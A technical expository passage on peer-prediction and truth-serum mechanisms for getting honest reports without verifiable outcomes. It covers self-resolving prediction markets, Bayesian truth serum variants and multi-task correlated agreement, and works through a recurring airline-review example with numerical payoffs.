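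Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 14 sets of human forecasts whose true outcomes were known. Seven came from two geopolitical forecasting projects and seven from studies by Prelec and colleagues on state capitals, art prices and other topics. With either the quadratic or the logarithmic rule, forecasters' surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with their true scores in nine of the 14 sets. The best competing method reached that level in at most six sets and the peer truth serum in none, although its inventors had not designed it to measure accuracy. The test shows that the website could identify good forecasters without knowing the outcomes. It gives little evidence about honesty, because the researchers calculated the surrogate scores afterwards and the forecasters had never responded to them.

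### Scoring against a better-informed forecast

A much simpler method is to score each forecast against the average of everyone's forecasts. Lehmann describes this as *proxy scoring* and notes that its inventors don't claim it makes honesty fully optimal. After her bad flight, the traveler believes there is a 60% chance that the airline is poor, but she expects the average forecast to be only 30%, so under the quadratic rule she should report 30%. She would report 60% only if she thought the average reflected everything she knew.

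She might think so if the other forecasters were much better than she is. In a 2021 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy. This group forecast more accurately than people on a flat fee and about as accurately as people scored against the actual outcomes. Lehmann points out that the result may depend on participants trusting the superforecasters to be close to the truth. It might not carry over to equally skilled people who score each other.

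*Self-resolving prediction markets* produce a better-informed forecaster by design. In an ordinary prediction market of the kind that Robin Hanson proposed, forecasters arrive one after another, see the current forecast and replace it with their own. When the outcome is known, the market pays each of them the score of her forecast minus the score of the one before it, so she earns money only by improving on it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last forecast. After every report, the market closes with a small probability α. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, and the market scores everyone else against the final forecast r. A forecaster who moved the market from q′ to q earns

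r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q′)].

This is the logarithmic score averaged over the two outcomes, weighted by the final forecast. It is a difference of two cross-entropies, which measure how badly one distribution predicts another. In the airline market, where the forecast starts at 20%, a traveler who moves it to 60% earns 0.92 if the final forecast is 90% and loses 0.60 if it is 5%.

The final forecaster knows more than anyone before her because she has seen all their forecasts. Suppose three travelers have a bad flight, a good one and another bad one. If they are honest, the forecast goes from 20% to 60%, then 40%, then 80%, the same final forecast that someone who had seen all three flights would make. Ann and Ben's problem of equal forecasts from unequal evidence doesn't arise here because, with only two possible types of airline and independent flights, the change in the odds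 contains all the evidence that later forecasters need.

If the traveler is honest and later forecasters believe her, she also expects the final forecast to equal her own on average. Further evidence could raise or lower that forecast, but if she expected it to be higher or lower on average, she would already have changed her own.

### Why the final forecaster must be far away

The traveler may still earn more by lying, because she can influence the forecast that determines her payment. Suppose the market starts at 20%, she has a good flight, and the next traveler will be the last. If she honestly reports 10%, she expects to earn 0.04. If she instead reports 60%, as she would after a bad flight, the next traveler believes her and moves the forecast to 90% or 40%, depending on his own flight. She then expects a final forecast of 47.5% and a payment of 0.16.

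Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example that scores forecasts by cross-entropy without subtracting the previous forecaster's score. One agent believes 49%, but could have believed 99% had she observed something else, and her successor knows almost nothing. She scores −0.693 if she tells the truth and about −0.055 if she claims 99%. The successor repeats whichever forecast she gives, and the score is higher when two forecasts agree on a near-certainty than when they agree on a toss-up.

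Keeping her forecast secret from the final forecaster would prevent this, but she would then have a reason to move her report toward the prior, as under proxy scoring. In either case, it helps if the final forecaster has a lot of independent evidence that she doesn't have. In the airline market, if one more traveler forecasts between her and the final one, the lie that earned her 0.16 earns her −0.01, less than the truth.

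The theorem covers every lie at every point in the market, so it requires a longer distance. It limits how far the final forecast that a traveler expects can be from her own belief, and in the airline example each additional forecaster multiplies this limit by √(0.6 × 0.1) + √(0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.845. With these figures, the formula requires at least 23 later forecasts. To score about 100 travelers, a website would therefore close the market with probability 1/123 after each report and pay the last 23 travelers a flat fee. Because nobody knows when the market will close, every traveler has about an 83% chance that the website will score her forecast.

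Under these rules, honesty is a strict *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. At every point in the market, a traveler who believes that the earlier reports were honest, and expects the later ones to be, does strictly best to be honest too. This requires a lot of the travelers:

- They are rational, indifferent to risk and share a prior, and they all know this about one another.
- Different observations lead to different forecasts.
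- Their observations are independent, given the airline's type.
- Every traveler's observation is informative to at least some minimum degree, and no possible observation is rarer than some minimum probability.

To choose k, the website needs to know these minimums and how much beliefs differ after different observations. Without that last figure, it can guarantee only that no lie gains more than a small amount. Independence is also easy to violate. If 20 of the last 23 travelers were on the same delayed plane, those 20 add little more evidence than one of them would.

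The market has other equilibria, but repeating the current forecast is not an attractive one, because a traveler who doesn't improve on the forecast scores zero. All payments depend on the final forecast, so travelers must wait until the market closes to be paid. Srinivasan and colleagues consider paying sooner by scoring each traveler against the forecast made a fixed number of steps later. But then the total cost has no upper limit, and forecasters could profit by alternating between 0% and 100%.

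The 2023 paper leaves experiments to future work. Lehmann mentions an earlier proposal for a market that closes at random and pays out at the closing price, and a real market in which psychologists traded on whether published findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid the traders based on the final prices. The market turned out to be right about 75% of the findings, and none of the traders objected. But when they traded, they had expected the replication results to determine their payments, so the case can't show how people behave when they know that only other people's forecasts will count.

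## Asking for both reports

A website that collects only answers has to know something about its travelers' beliefs to pay them properly for those answers, and one that collects only predictions has to infer from them what the travelers' flights were like. A website that asks each traveler for both doesn't have to do either. It can score her prediction against her peers' answers and use their predictions to determine how common each answer should be.

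### The two scores of the Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that turn out more common than people collectively predicted. Let x̄(k) be the share of travelers who give the answer k, and let ȳ(k) be the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, which is what one gets by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. A traveler who answers k earns the *information score*

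ln [x̄(k) / ȳ(k)].

The surprisingly popular rule makes nearly the same comparison, but uses it to choose an answer instead of to pay people. The traveler also earns a *prediction score*. If she predicted the share y(k) for each answer k, it is

Σ x̄(k) ln [y(k) / x̄(k)].

This is the logarithmic rule minus a term she can't influence, so she does best by predicting honestly. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less.

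Suppose a very large number of travelers on one airline answer honestly. If the airline is poor, 60% of them report a bad flight and predict 40%, while the rest report a good flight and predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "bad" is 0.40^0.6 × 0.15^0.4, or about 0.270, so the answer "bad" earns ln(0.60/0.270) = 0.798. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Poor airline | Ordinary airline |
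|---|---|---|
| Share answering "bad" | 60% | 10% |
| Mean prediction for "bad" | 27.0% | 16.5% |
| Mean prediction for "good" | 69.0% | 82.1% |
| Information score for "bad" | 0.798 | −0.504 |
| Information score for "good" | −0.545 | 0.092 |

The traveler doesn't know which column applies. After a bad flight, she thinks the airline is poor with probability 0.6, so she expects 0.6 × 0.798 − 0.4 × 0.504 = 0.277 from answering "bad" and −0.290 from answering "good". After a good flight, that probability is only 0.1, and she expects 0.028 from "good" and −0.373 from "bad". She expects more from answering honestly in both cases, even though a traveler who had a bad flight believes most of her peers will disagree with her.

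Output agreement rewarded a traveler for staying at home and answering "good". When the mechanism asks for both reports, doing this earns her −0.035 on average, while flying and answering honestly earns 0.078.

### Why honesty maximizes the information score

Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023), derive the result from the theory of forecasting. Let ω be the airline's type. In a very large population, the share of honest travelers who answer y is Pr(y | ω). A peer who observed z predicts the share Pr(y | z). Because the geometric mean averages logarithms, the information score for answering y is the average, over all peers, of

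ln [Pr(y | ω) / Pr(y | z)].

Flights are independent given the airline's type, so Pr(y | ω) equals Pr(y | ω, z). Bayes' rule then turns the ratio around:

Pr(y | ω, z) / Pr(y | z) = Pr(ω | y, z) / Pr(ω | z).

The traveler's answer doesn't affect the denominator on the right. The remaining term, ln Pr(ω | y, z), is the logarithmic score of a forecast about the airline by somebody who knew about the peer's flight and had observed y on her own flight. The traveler wants that forecast to match what she would believe if she knew about the peer's flight, and it does only if she really observed y. This holds for every z, so she doesn't need to know how the peer's flight went.

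For example, suppose the airline is poor, her peer had a bad flight, and she answers "bad". The left-hand ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. On the right, the chance that the airline is poor is 90% given two bad flights and 60% given one, so the ratio is 0.9/0.6, which is also 1.5.

An honest traveler's average information score is therefore the average of ln [Pr(ω | x, z) / Pr(ω | z)], where x is her own observation. This average is called the *mutual information* between x and ω given z. It measures how much her flight adds to what the peer's flight already reveals about the airline, and in the example it is the 0.078 above. Faltings presents a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that uses the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that transforming an observation can't make it more informative about something else. If the traveler reports by some other rule, her average score is at most the mutual information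 between her reports and ω given z, which can't exceed the mutual information for her observations.

The website needs no knowledge of anyone's beliefs, but the proof relies on several assumptions about the travelers. They must share a prior, and each traveler's peers must report both their observations and their predictions honestly. Their flights must be independent draws from the same distribution, given the airline's type. Different observations must lead to different beliefs about the airline. There must also be enough travelers for the share of each answer to settle at its true probability.

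### What the total score measures

Adding the two scores gives a simpler quantity. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, prove that an honest respondent's total is the logarithm of the probability she assigns to the true state of the world, minus the average of that logarithm over all respondents. A traveler who had a bad flight on a poor airline gives "poor" a probability of 0.6. Of her fellow passengers, 60% do the same and 40% give it 0.1. Her total is therefore

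ln 0.6 − (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.1) = 0.717.

| Total score | Poor airline | Ordinary airline |
|---|---|---|
| After a bad flight | 0.717 | −0.730 |
| After a good flight | −1.075 | 0.081 |

The website can thus see which travelers were better informed about the airline, although it never asked about the airline and doesn't know the prior. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, later truth serums that work without knowledge of the prior lack this property. Cvitanić and colleagues also show that the property is hard to obtain in any other way. If honest people's earnings depend only on the probabilities that they and others gave to the true state, apart from how common each observation is, then people who gave the true state a higher probability must earn more. Under some further smoothness conditions, the payments must also be logarithmic.

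Each total is measured from the average, so the totals sum to zero and the website pays nothing overall. But a traveler who has had a good flight expects to lose 0.035, so the website would have to pay her a fixed fee to get her to take part.

### Why small groups can break it

The proof replaced each answer's share with its true probability. In a small group the two can differ widely, and an answer that nobody else gives has a share of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Witkowski and Parkes set out Prelec's formula for finite groups, which avoids the infinity by smoothing the counts. To compare a traveler with a peer, the website leaves out both their answers, counts the rest, and adds one imaginary answer of each kind.

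With three travelers, only one real answer remains. The smoothed share of "bad" is 2/3 if that answer is "bad" and 1/3 if it is "good", but the traveler who gave it predicted only 40% in the first case and 15% in the second. The answer "bad" is therefore surprisingly common in both cases, and it earns ln[(1/3)/0.15] = 0.80 even when the remaining traveler said "good". The answer "good" is always surprisingly rare. After a good flight, a traveler expects 0.76 from each comparison if she lies and −0.29 if she is honest, so everyone does best to answer "bad".

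As the group grows, the imaginary answers matter less. With the beliefs in the airline example, answering honestly becomes the best strategy once there are 13 travelers. If everyone reasoned like the frequent flyer, it would take more than 30. A website's operators can't tell which number applies if they don't know the travelers' beliefs.

The error can also go the other way. In an example by Witkowski and Parkes, three agents share a prior under which "high" is the more common observation. An agent who has observed "high" expects a score of −0.450 if she reports it and 0.298 if she reports "low". Faltings writes that attempts to determine how many reports such mechanisms need have produced nothing usable, and he considers the mechanisms interesting mainly for their elegant theory.

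### Letting a peer's prediction set the cutoff

Witkowski and Parkes built their *robust* Bayesian truth serum for groups as small as three, but it handles only two possible observations. To score a traveler, the website picks two of her peers and takes the first one's prediction, y, of the share of bad flights. If the traveler answers "bad", the website raises y by δ, and if she answers "good", it lowers y by δ. δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The website then scores the shifted prediction against the second peer's answer with the quadratic rule. The traveler's own prediction earns her a separate quadratic score against the same answer.

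Under the quadratic rule, she prefers whichever of two forecasts is closer to her belief. The two shifted predictions are equally far from y, the first peer's prediction, so she should answer "bad" exactly when she thinks the probability that the second peer had a bad flight is higher than y. In the minimal mechanisms, the website had to work out this cutoff from what it knew about beliefs.

For honesty to be best, the cutoff must separate the belief she holds after a bad flight from the one she holds after a good flight. To see that it does, suppose she also knew how the first peer's flight went:

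| First peer's flight | First peer's prediction | Shifted if she says "bad" | Shifted if she says "good" | Her belief if her flight was bad | Her belief if her flight was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 0% | 55% | 30% |
| Good | 15% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 12.4% |

In each row, the peer's prediction must lie between her two possible beliefs. The peer knows about only one of the two flights she knows about, so the peer's prediction is a weighted average of the beliefs the second flight could lead to. In the first row, for example, 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%. Since honesty is best in both rows, she doesn't have to know which one applies.

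With a quadratic rule scaled to run from 0 to 1, she expects a score of 0.75 from answering "bad" after a bad flight and 0.60 from answering "good". After a good flight, she expects 0.85 from "good" and 0.81 from "bad". The logarithmic rule would not work here, because under it the closer of two forecasts does not always have the higher expected score.

The two scores always add up to between 0 and 2, so the website never has to charge anyone. It can also score travelers in groups of three as they arrive and publish their answers right away. The original truth serum has to keep all answers secret until the survey ends.

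### Dividing by a peer's prediction

With more than two possible observations, the website can't simply shift a prediction up or down, so Radanovic and Faltings pay for matches in their *multi-valued* robust truth serum. The traveler receives 1/y(r) if her answer r matches her peer's, where y(r) is the probability that the peer predicted for r, and nothing otherwise. The website also scores her own prediction against the peer's answer with a strictly proper rule.

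The peer truth serum divides the reward for a match by the prior, which the website has to know. When agents give both reports, the website instead divides the reward by the posterior that the peer reported.

Suppose the peer is honest. She matches the peer on an answer y only if the peer observed y, and in that case the peer predicted Pr(y | y) for that answer. After observing x, she therefore expects to earn

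Pr(y | x) / Pr(y | y)

from answering y. For the honest answer, the ratio is exactly 1. For every other answer it is less than 1, provided that

Pr(y | x) < Pr(y | y) for every y other than x.

This is the self-predicting condition for agents with common beliefs, and it is all the proof requires apart from honest peers.

In the airline example, a match on "bad" pays 1/0.40 = 2.5 and a match on "good" pays 1/0.85, or about 1.18. After a bad flight, the traveler expects 0.40 × 2.5 = 1 from answering "bad" and 0.60/0.85 = 0.706 from answering "good". After a good flight, she expects 1 from "good" and 0.375 from "bad". A single peer is enough, however many observations are possible. But a peer's careless prediction can make a match very expensive. If a peer reported a bad flight but predicted that only 1% of flights go badly, a match would pay 100.

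Radanovic and Faltings argue that the condition holds widely when people sample the same thing. Their example is restaurant customers who report whether the service was slow, normal or fast. In the standard model for such categories, a customer's prior is equivalent to having seen A imaginary visits, of which a were slow. A customer who has had slow service then predicts it for another customer with probability (a + 1)/(A + 1), and one who has had normal or fast service does so with probability a/(A + 1).

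The condition can fail when one observation is a more extreme form of another. Suppose the website divides bad flights into "late" and "stranded". On an ordinary airline, 7.5% of passengers are late and 2.5% are stranded, while on a poor one 30% are late and 30% are stranded. The total shares of bad flights are still 10% and 60%. Travelers then believe:

| Her own flight | Airline is poor | Peer's flight was good | Peer was late | Peer was stranded |
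|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | 0.850 | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.188 | 0.163 |
| Stranded | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.244 | 0.231 |

Being stranded is stronger evidence of a poor airline than being late, and poor airlines also have many late flights. The stranded traveler therefore assigns a higher probability to a peer's flight being late than the late traveler does. She expects 1 from answering "stranded" but 0.244/0.188 = 1.30 from answering "late", so she plays down what happened to her. Under the peer truth serum, the same beliefs would make the late traveler exaggerate. In a large enough population, the original truth serum would keep both honest, because it requires only that the two experiences lead to different beliefs about the airline.

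### Why separate scores are not enough

Both robust truth serums are *decomposable*, which means that they add a score for the answer to a score for the prediction, and neither score depends on the agent's other report. The score for the answer may still use anything her peers reported. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more possible observations, no decomposable mechanism is strictly proper for all agents who satisfy only the common belief condition. A different formula of this kind would therefore still need a further condition, such as the self-predicting condition.

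The prediction is not the obstacle, since a proper scoring rule takes care of it. The difficulty is the score for the answer. Consider a single honest peer, and what a traveler gains by answering "late" instead of "stranded". Call this gain L if the peer reports "late", S if the peer reports "stranded" and G if the peer reports "good". Each gain may depend on the prediction that comes with the peer's report. A traveler who was late must expect a positive gain, and one who was stranded must expect a negative one:

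Pr(late | late) L + Pr(stranded | late) S + Pr(good | late) G > 0

Pr(late | stranded) L + Pr(stranded | stranded) S + Pr(good | stranded) G < 0

Now suppose the stranded hold the same belief as the late, except that they think a late flight is less likely for a peer by a small amount ε, and a good flight more likely by ε. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels S and leaves ε(L − G) > 0, so L must be greater than G.

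In a second population, late travelers and those with good flights have the same beliefs as in the first, but stranded travelers differ in the opposite direction. They think a late flight is more likely than late travelers do, by ε, and a good flight less likely. The same subtraction now requires G to be greater than L. But L depends only on the prediction of a peer who was late, and G depends only on the prediction of a peer whose flight was good. Those predictions are the same in both populations, so L and G are also the same, and no payments satisfy both requirements.

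The argument requires at least three possible observations. With only two, any probability taken from one would have to go to the other, and the gains in the comparison would depend on the belief that changes between the populations. The argument also fails under the self-predicting condition, which rules out the second population. Radanovic and Faltings show in a separate lemma that adding more peers doesn't help.

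Their proof allows any set of posteriors, even if no single joint distribution could produce them all, so it covers more belief systems than a population of consistent Bayesians could have. The original truth serum also becomes decomposable as the number of agents approaches infinity. It is not a counterexample, because it relies on observations being independent given the state of the world and on an infinite population to reveal that state.

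### Penalizing equal answers with unequal predictions

The theorem does not rule out mechanisms in which the score for the answer depends on the agent's own prediction. In his thesis, Radanovic presents one such mechanism, the *divergence-based* Bayesian truth serum. Under the common belief condition, two honest agents who give the same answer also give the same prediction, so when two agents give the same answer but different predictions, at least one of them is misreporting something.

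In a simple version, the website uses a strictly proper rule to score the traveler's prediction against a peer's answer. If her answer matches the peer's, the website also subtracts a penalty that is zero when their predictions are equal and grows with the distance between them.

Suppose an agent's peers are honest. If she is honest too, her prediction earns the highest possible expected score and she never incurs a penalty. If she changes her prediction, her expected score falls. If she predicts honestly but misreports her observation, some peer may have observed what she claims, and that peer's prediction will differ from hers. Every observation has a positive probability, so her expected penalty is positive. Honesty is therefore her unique best reply, assuming only the common belief condition and stochastic relevance.

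This restores the right incentives for the stranded traveler. If she answers "late", she has a 24.4% chance of matching a peer who was late. That peer predicted 65% good, 18.8% late and 16.3% stranded, while she predicted 52.5%, 24.4% and 23.1%. If the penalty is the squared distance between their predictions, she would lose 0.024 when they match, or about 0.006 on average. The website can multiply the penalty by any positive number to make it large enough to matter, since honest travelers never incur it.

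That last claim holds only if beliefs are common. If there are again two possible answers and the frequent flyer's peers reason like the original traveler, she predicts 22% after a bad flight, while they predict 40%. She expects a penalty of 0.014 if she honestly answers "bad". Answering "good" lowers the expected penalty to 0.008, because she will mostly match peers who predicted 15%, which is closer to her 22%. She therefore lies, and a larger multiple of the penalty would strengthen her reason to do so.

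### Passing one traveler's answer to another

All these versions ask everyone for a complete prediction, which becomes tedious with more than a few possible answers. Other designs change who predicts what. *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) splits the work into two rounds. In the first, everyone reports an observation. In the second, the website shows each agent one other agent's answer and asks her to predict the remaining agents' answers. Each agent earns a proper score for her own prediction, plus the score of the agent who saw her answer.

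With three travelers, the second uses the first's answer to predict the third's. If the second traveler had a bad flight, she predicts a 55% chance that the third will answer "bad" when the first answers "bad", and a 30% chance when the first answers "good". The first traveler wants this prediction to be as accurate as possible, so she tells the truth. The second traveler works out what each answer implies, which the website did in peer prediction. After a bad flight, the first traveler expects a score of 0.775 from answering honestly and 0.731 from lying, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. After a good flight, she expects 0.876 from answering honestly and 0.841 from lying.

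This design also gives the stranded traveler a reason to report honestly, because being stranded and being late have different implications for the airline whatever the second traveler observed. In general, it requires *second-order stochastic relevance*: for any two observations, there must be someone whose predictions would depend on which of the two she heard reported, even given what she has observed herself. Zhang and Chen consider this only slightly stronger than ordinary stochastic relevance. But it excludes the simple case where all three travelers were on the same plane and each knows for certain whether it was late, because the second then learns nothing new from the first one's answer. Output agreement works perfectly in that case.

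The agents need a common prior but don't have to be alike. One traveler may have flown in business class and another in economy, as long as everyone knows how these experiences are related. A website that can't run two rounds can instead ask for a separate prediction for each answer it could have shown, but this makes the questionnaire much longer.

### One question each for three people

Schoenebeck and Yu reduce the work further by giving three agents different roles. The *source* and the *target* each report an observation, and the *expert* predicts the target's report twice, once before seeing the source's report and once after. The expert earns the logarithmic score of each prediction.

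In one version, the source earns the score of the second prediction minus three times the score of the first, and the target earns nothing. Subtracting the first score doesn't affect the source's incentives, because the expert makes the first prediction before seeing the source's report. With the subtraction, the three together earn twice the improvement in the expert's prediction. On average, that improvement is again a mutual information, so they can't raise their total by agreeing to report less than they know. The website assigns the roles of source and target at random to give the target a reason to be honest.

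In the other version, the expert predicts the target's report before and after learning the source's report, and the target earns the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score. Suppose the expert has had a bad flight and gives a 40% chance that the target will report "bad", then raises it to 55% after learning that the source reported "bad". The target earns ln(0.55/0.40) = 0.32 for reporting "bad" and ln(0.45/0.60) = −0.29 for reporting "good". If the source had reported "good", the expert would have lowered the prediction to 30%, and the target would have earned −0.29 for "bad" and 0.15 for "good".

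Given that the expert had a bad flight, a target who also had a bad flight believes the source will report "bad" with probability 0.55. The target therefore expects a payment of 0.046 from honesty and −0.089 from lying. If the target's flight was good, that probability is 0.30, and the expected payments are 0.022 from honesty and −0.106 from lying.

The original truth serum is the same mechanism on a larger scale, with a peer's prediction as the first prediction and the actual share of each answer as the second. The turned-around ratio in the honesty proof applies to both, which is why the target's payment has to be logarithmic. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with three possible observations where, under the quadratic rule, the target earns an average of 0.088 for honesty and 0.099 for reporting one observation as another.

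The website can also ask all its questions in one round. It picks a possible source report at random, asks the expert what she would predict if the source gave that report, and pays her for the prediction only if the source does give it. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to what actually happened, so the website can ask her for the probability of just one possible target report and pay her only if that report also occurs. The source, the target and the expert then each answer only one question.

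### Choice-matching

*Choice-matching* asks the same two questions as the truth serum, but its payment is easier to explain. In the version in the lecture slides *Truth-Incentive Surveys*, each respondent gives an answer and predicts everyone else's. Her payment is a weighted average of her own prediction's score and the average score of the predictions by others who gave the same answer. She gets nothing unless every possible answer was chosen by at least one other respondent.

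Her answer determines whose predictions she is scored on. After a bad flight, the traveler believes that 40% is the best prediction. If she answers "bad", the website pairs her with people who predicted 40%, and she expects their prediction to earn a quadratic score of 0.52. If she answers "good", it pairs her with people who predicted 15%, and she expects a score of only 0.395. In a large group, peer prediction would give her the same payments, but this method doesn't require knowledge of her beliefs.

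People who give the same answer don't need identical beliefs. A respondent's prediction only needs to be closer to the predictions of others who share her honest answer than to those of people who don't. The scoring rule determines how distance is measured. The frequent flyer still fails this test among travelers like the original one. After a bad flight she predicts 22%, which is closer to the 15% predicted by travelers whose honest answer differs from hers than to the 40% predicted by those who share it.

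The second question can be about something other than people's answers to the first. *Truth-Incentive Surveys* gives the example of a company that wants honest ratings of a new product, from one to five stars. Each respondent also chooses one of several existing products as a reward. With some probability she receives the product she chose, and otherwise she receives one chosen by a random respondent who gave the same rating. This gives her a reason to choose the rating given by people whose tastes are most like hers, as long as people who rate the new product alike also tend to like the same existing ones. In a survey about whether the 2009 fiscal stimulus sped up the American recovery, the second question could ask for a forecast of unemployment.

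If the company asks for predictions, it can limit them to the share of ratings that will be above three stars and the share that will be below. It can also skip the prediction question for some respondents, because the predictions of others who gave the same answer are enough to reward an honest answer. The divergence-based truth serum needs a prediction from everyone, because it compares each agent's prediction with a peer's.

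## Using many similar tasks instead of a prediction report

A website can use travelers' predictions to learn how common each answer should be. If it covers many airlines, it can instead estimate this from their reviews. For example, if 20% of the reviews of other airlines are "bad", it can expect the same share for an airline nobody has reviewed yet. The original peer prediction method requires the center to know agents' beliefs. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the same two ways around this requirement: the center can ask agents for their beliefs, or it can have them answer many questions of the same kind.

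### Agreement on one airline minus agreement across airlines

Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced a mechanism of this kind for questions with two answers in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Suppose a traveler reviews airlines A and B, and a peer reviews B and C. The website then takes these steps:

1. It pays each of them 1 if their answers about B agree.
2. It deducts 1 from each of them if her answer about A is the same as his answer about C.
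3. It doesn't tell them in advance which airline they share.

If both are honest, they agree about B with probability 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.76. Their answers about A and C are independent, so those match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Each therefore expects to earn 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08. If both always answer "good", they always agree about B but always incur the deduction too, so they earn nothing, whereas output agreement would pay them in full.

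The payments are noisy. An honest traveler earns 1 with probability 0.24 and loses 1 with probability 0.16, so she needs about 170 shared airlines for her average payment to be above zero with 95% probability.

Her expected payment is the same if we compare her answer about B with the peer's answers about both B and C, which makes it easier to see why she tells the truth. After a bad flight, she thinks he will say "bad" about B with probability 0.40 and about C with probability 0.20. Answering "bad" therefore earns her 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and answering "good" earns 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. After a good flight, "good" earns 0.05 and "bad" earns −0.05. The cutoff for answering "bad" is the share of bad flights on other airlines. In the mirror-image country, where 80% of flights go badly, the cutoff would move to 80%, even if the website had no information about which country it was in. Because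 the cutoff adjusts this way, the impossibility result for minimal mechanisms doesn't apply to repeated tasks.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a short proof that works for all patterns of reporting at once. For each pair of observations i and j, they calculate

Δ(i, j) = Pr(i, j) − Pr(i) Pr(j),

the probability that two travelers on the same airline observe i and j, minus the probability that two travelers on different airlines do.

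| | Peer's flight bad | Peer's flight good |
|---|---|---|
| Her flight bad | 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 | 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 |
| Her flight good | 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 | 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 |

The expected payment is the sum of the entries for which the two travelers give the same answer. Honest travelers collect both positive entries and neither negative one, for a total of 0.08, and no pair of strategies can earn more. Every row and column adds up to zero, so a traveler who ignores her flights has an expected payment of zero, whatever her peer does. The only other way to earn 0.08 is for both travelers to say "good" after bad flights and "bad" after good ones. Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism *strongly truthful* if it pays more when everyone is honest than under any other pattern except such a relabeling. Two agents and three tasks are enough for this guarantee.

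### Correlated agreement

With more than two answers, paying for exact matches can fail. Divide bad flights again into "late" and "stranded". Over all airlines, 80% of flights are good, 12% are late and 8% leave the passenger stranded, and the entries of Δ are:

| | Peer good | Peer late | Peer stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0400 | −0.0180 | −0.0220 |
| Late | −0.0180 | 0.0081 | 0.0099 |
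| Stranded | −0.0220 | 0.0099 | 0.0121 |

Honest travelers earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.0602. If everyone who was late says "stranded", travelers also earn the two entries of 0.0099, which brings the total to 0.08. A late traveler gains by exaggerating even if her peers are honest, because she expects 0.163 − 0.08 = 0.083 from "stranded" and 0.188 − 0.12 = 0.068 from "late".

Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching is strongly truthful if observations are *categorical*, meaning that when an agent observes one thing, a peer becomes less likely than before to have observed anything else. This is plausible if the question is whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but not if the possible answers include both "ape" and "monkey". It is also implausible for grades, because a grader who gives an essay one point will think it more likely than before that a colleague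 gives it two. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students on a large online learning platform had given one another on 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Their *correlated agreement* mechanism keeps the same steps but counts any pair of answers with a positive Δ as a match, so here "late" and "stranded" match each other as well as themselves. Honest travelers collect every positive entry, 0.08 in total, so no other way of reporting can pay more. Travelers who ignore their flights still earn zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this combination *informed truthfulness*, and it holds for any number of answers and any correlations.

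But the late traveler now earns the same whether she says "late" or "stranded", because the two rows have the same signs, so she has no incentive to lie or to be precise. With grades, the rows usually differ. A grade of one matches one and two, while a grade of two matches one, two and three. A grader who changes a one to a two therefore gets credit for agreeing with threes, which a grader who honestly reports a one would rarely encounter. In the data from the learning platform, about half the questions had two grades that the mechanism scored identically. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no other mechanism of this form, given only the signs of Δ, is strongly truthful in more cases.

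If the website doesn't know the signs, it can estimate them from the reports. It splits the tasks at random into two halves and scores each half with the signs estimated from the other, so that an answer never affects the rule used to score it. Travelers can't gain much by misreporting to distort the signs, because even if they could choose the signs freely, no combination of signs and answers would pay them more than honest answers scored with the true signs. The number of tasks the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a five-star rating needs about 16 times as many tasks as a yes-or-no question.

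### Report frequencies in place of the prior

The multi-task mechanisms in Radanovic's thesis use other tasks to reconstruct the quantities that earlier mechanisms had to know or ask for. One of them rebuilds peer prediction. Suppose a traveler answers "bad". The website finds two other airlines on which a randomly chosen reviewer also said "bad", and looks at one further review of each. If travelers all experience airlines in the same way, each further review is "bad" with probability 0.40, which is the prediction that her answer implies. The website pays

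1/2 + [the further review of one airline matches her peer's answer] − 1/2 × [the two further reviews match each other],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. On average, this is the quadratic score of the implied prediction. After a bad flight, she expects 0.76 from "bad" and about 0.70 from "good".

The website never calculates the 40%, so it doesn't need anyone's prior, and priors can differ from person to person. The frequent flyer expects those further reviews to be "bad" only 22% of the time, but she also predicts 22% for her peer, so she too does best by being honest.

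The method needs at least two other airlines for every possible answer, or four in this case. It also pays nothing unless every possible answer appears at least twice among the sampled reviews. If it required this only of the traveler's own answer, she could raise her chance of being paid by giving a common answer. The requirement is met only 15% of the time with four other airlines, but 93% of the time with 20.

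Radanovic's *logarithmic peer truth serum* rebuilds the information score of the Bayesian truth serum. For an answer x, it pays

ln (share of x among peers on the same airline / share of x on other airlines).

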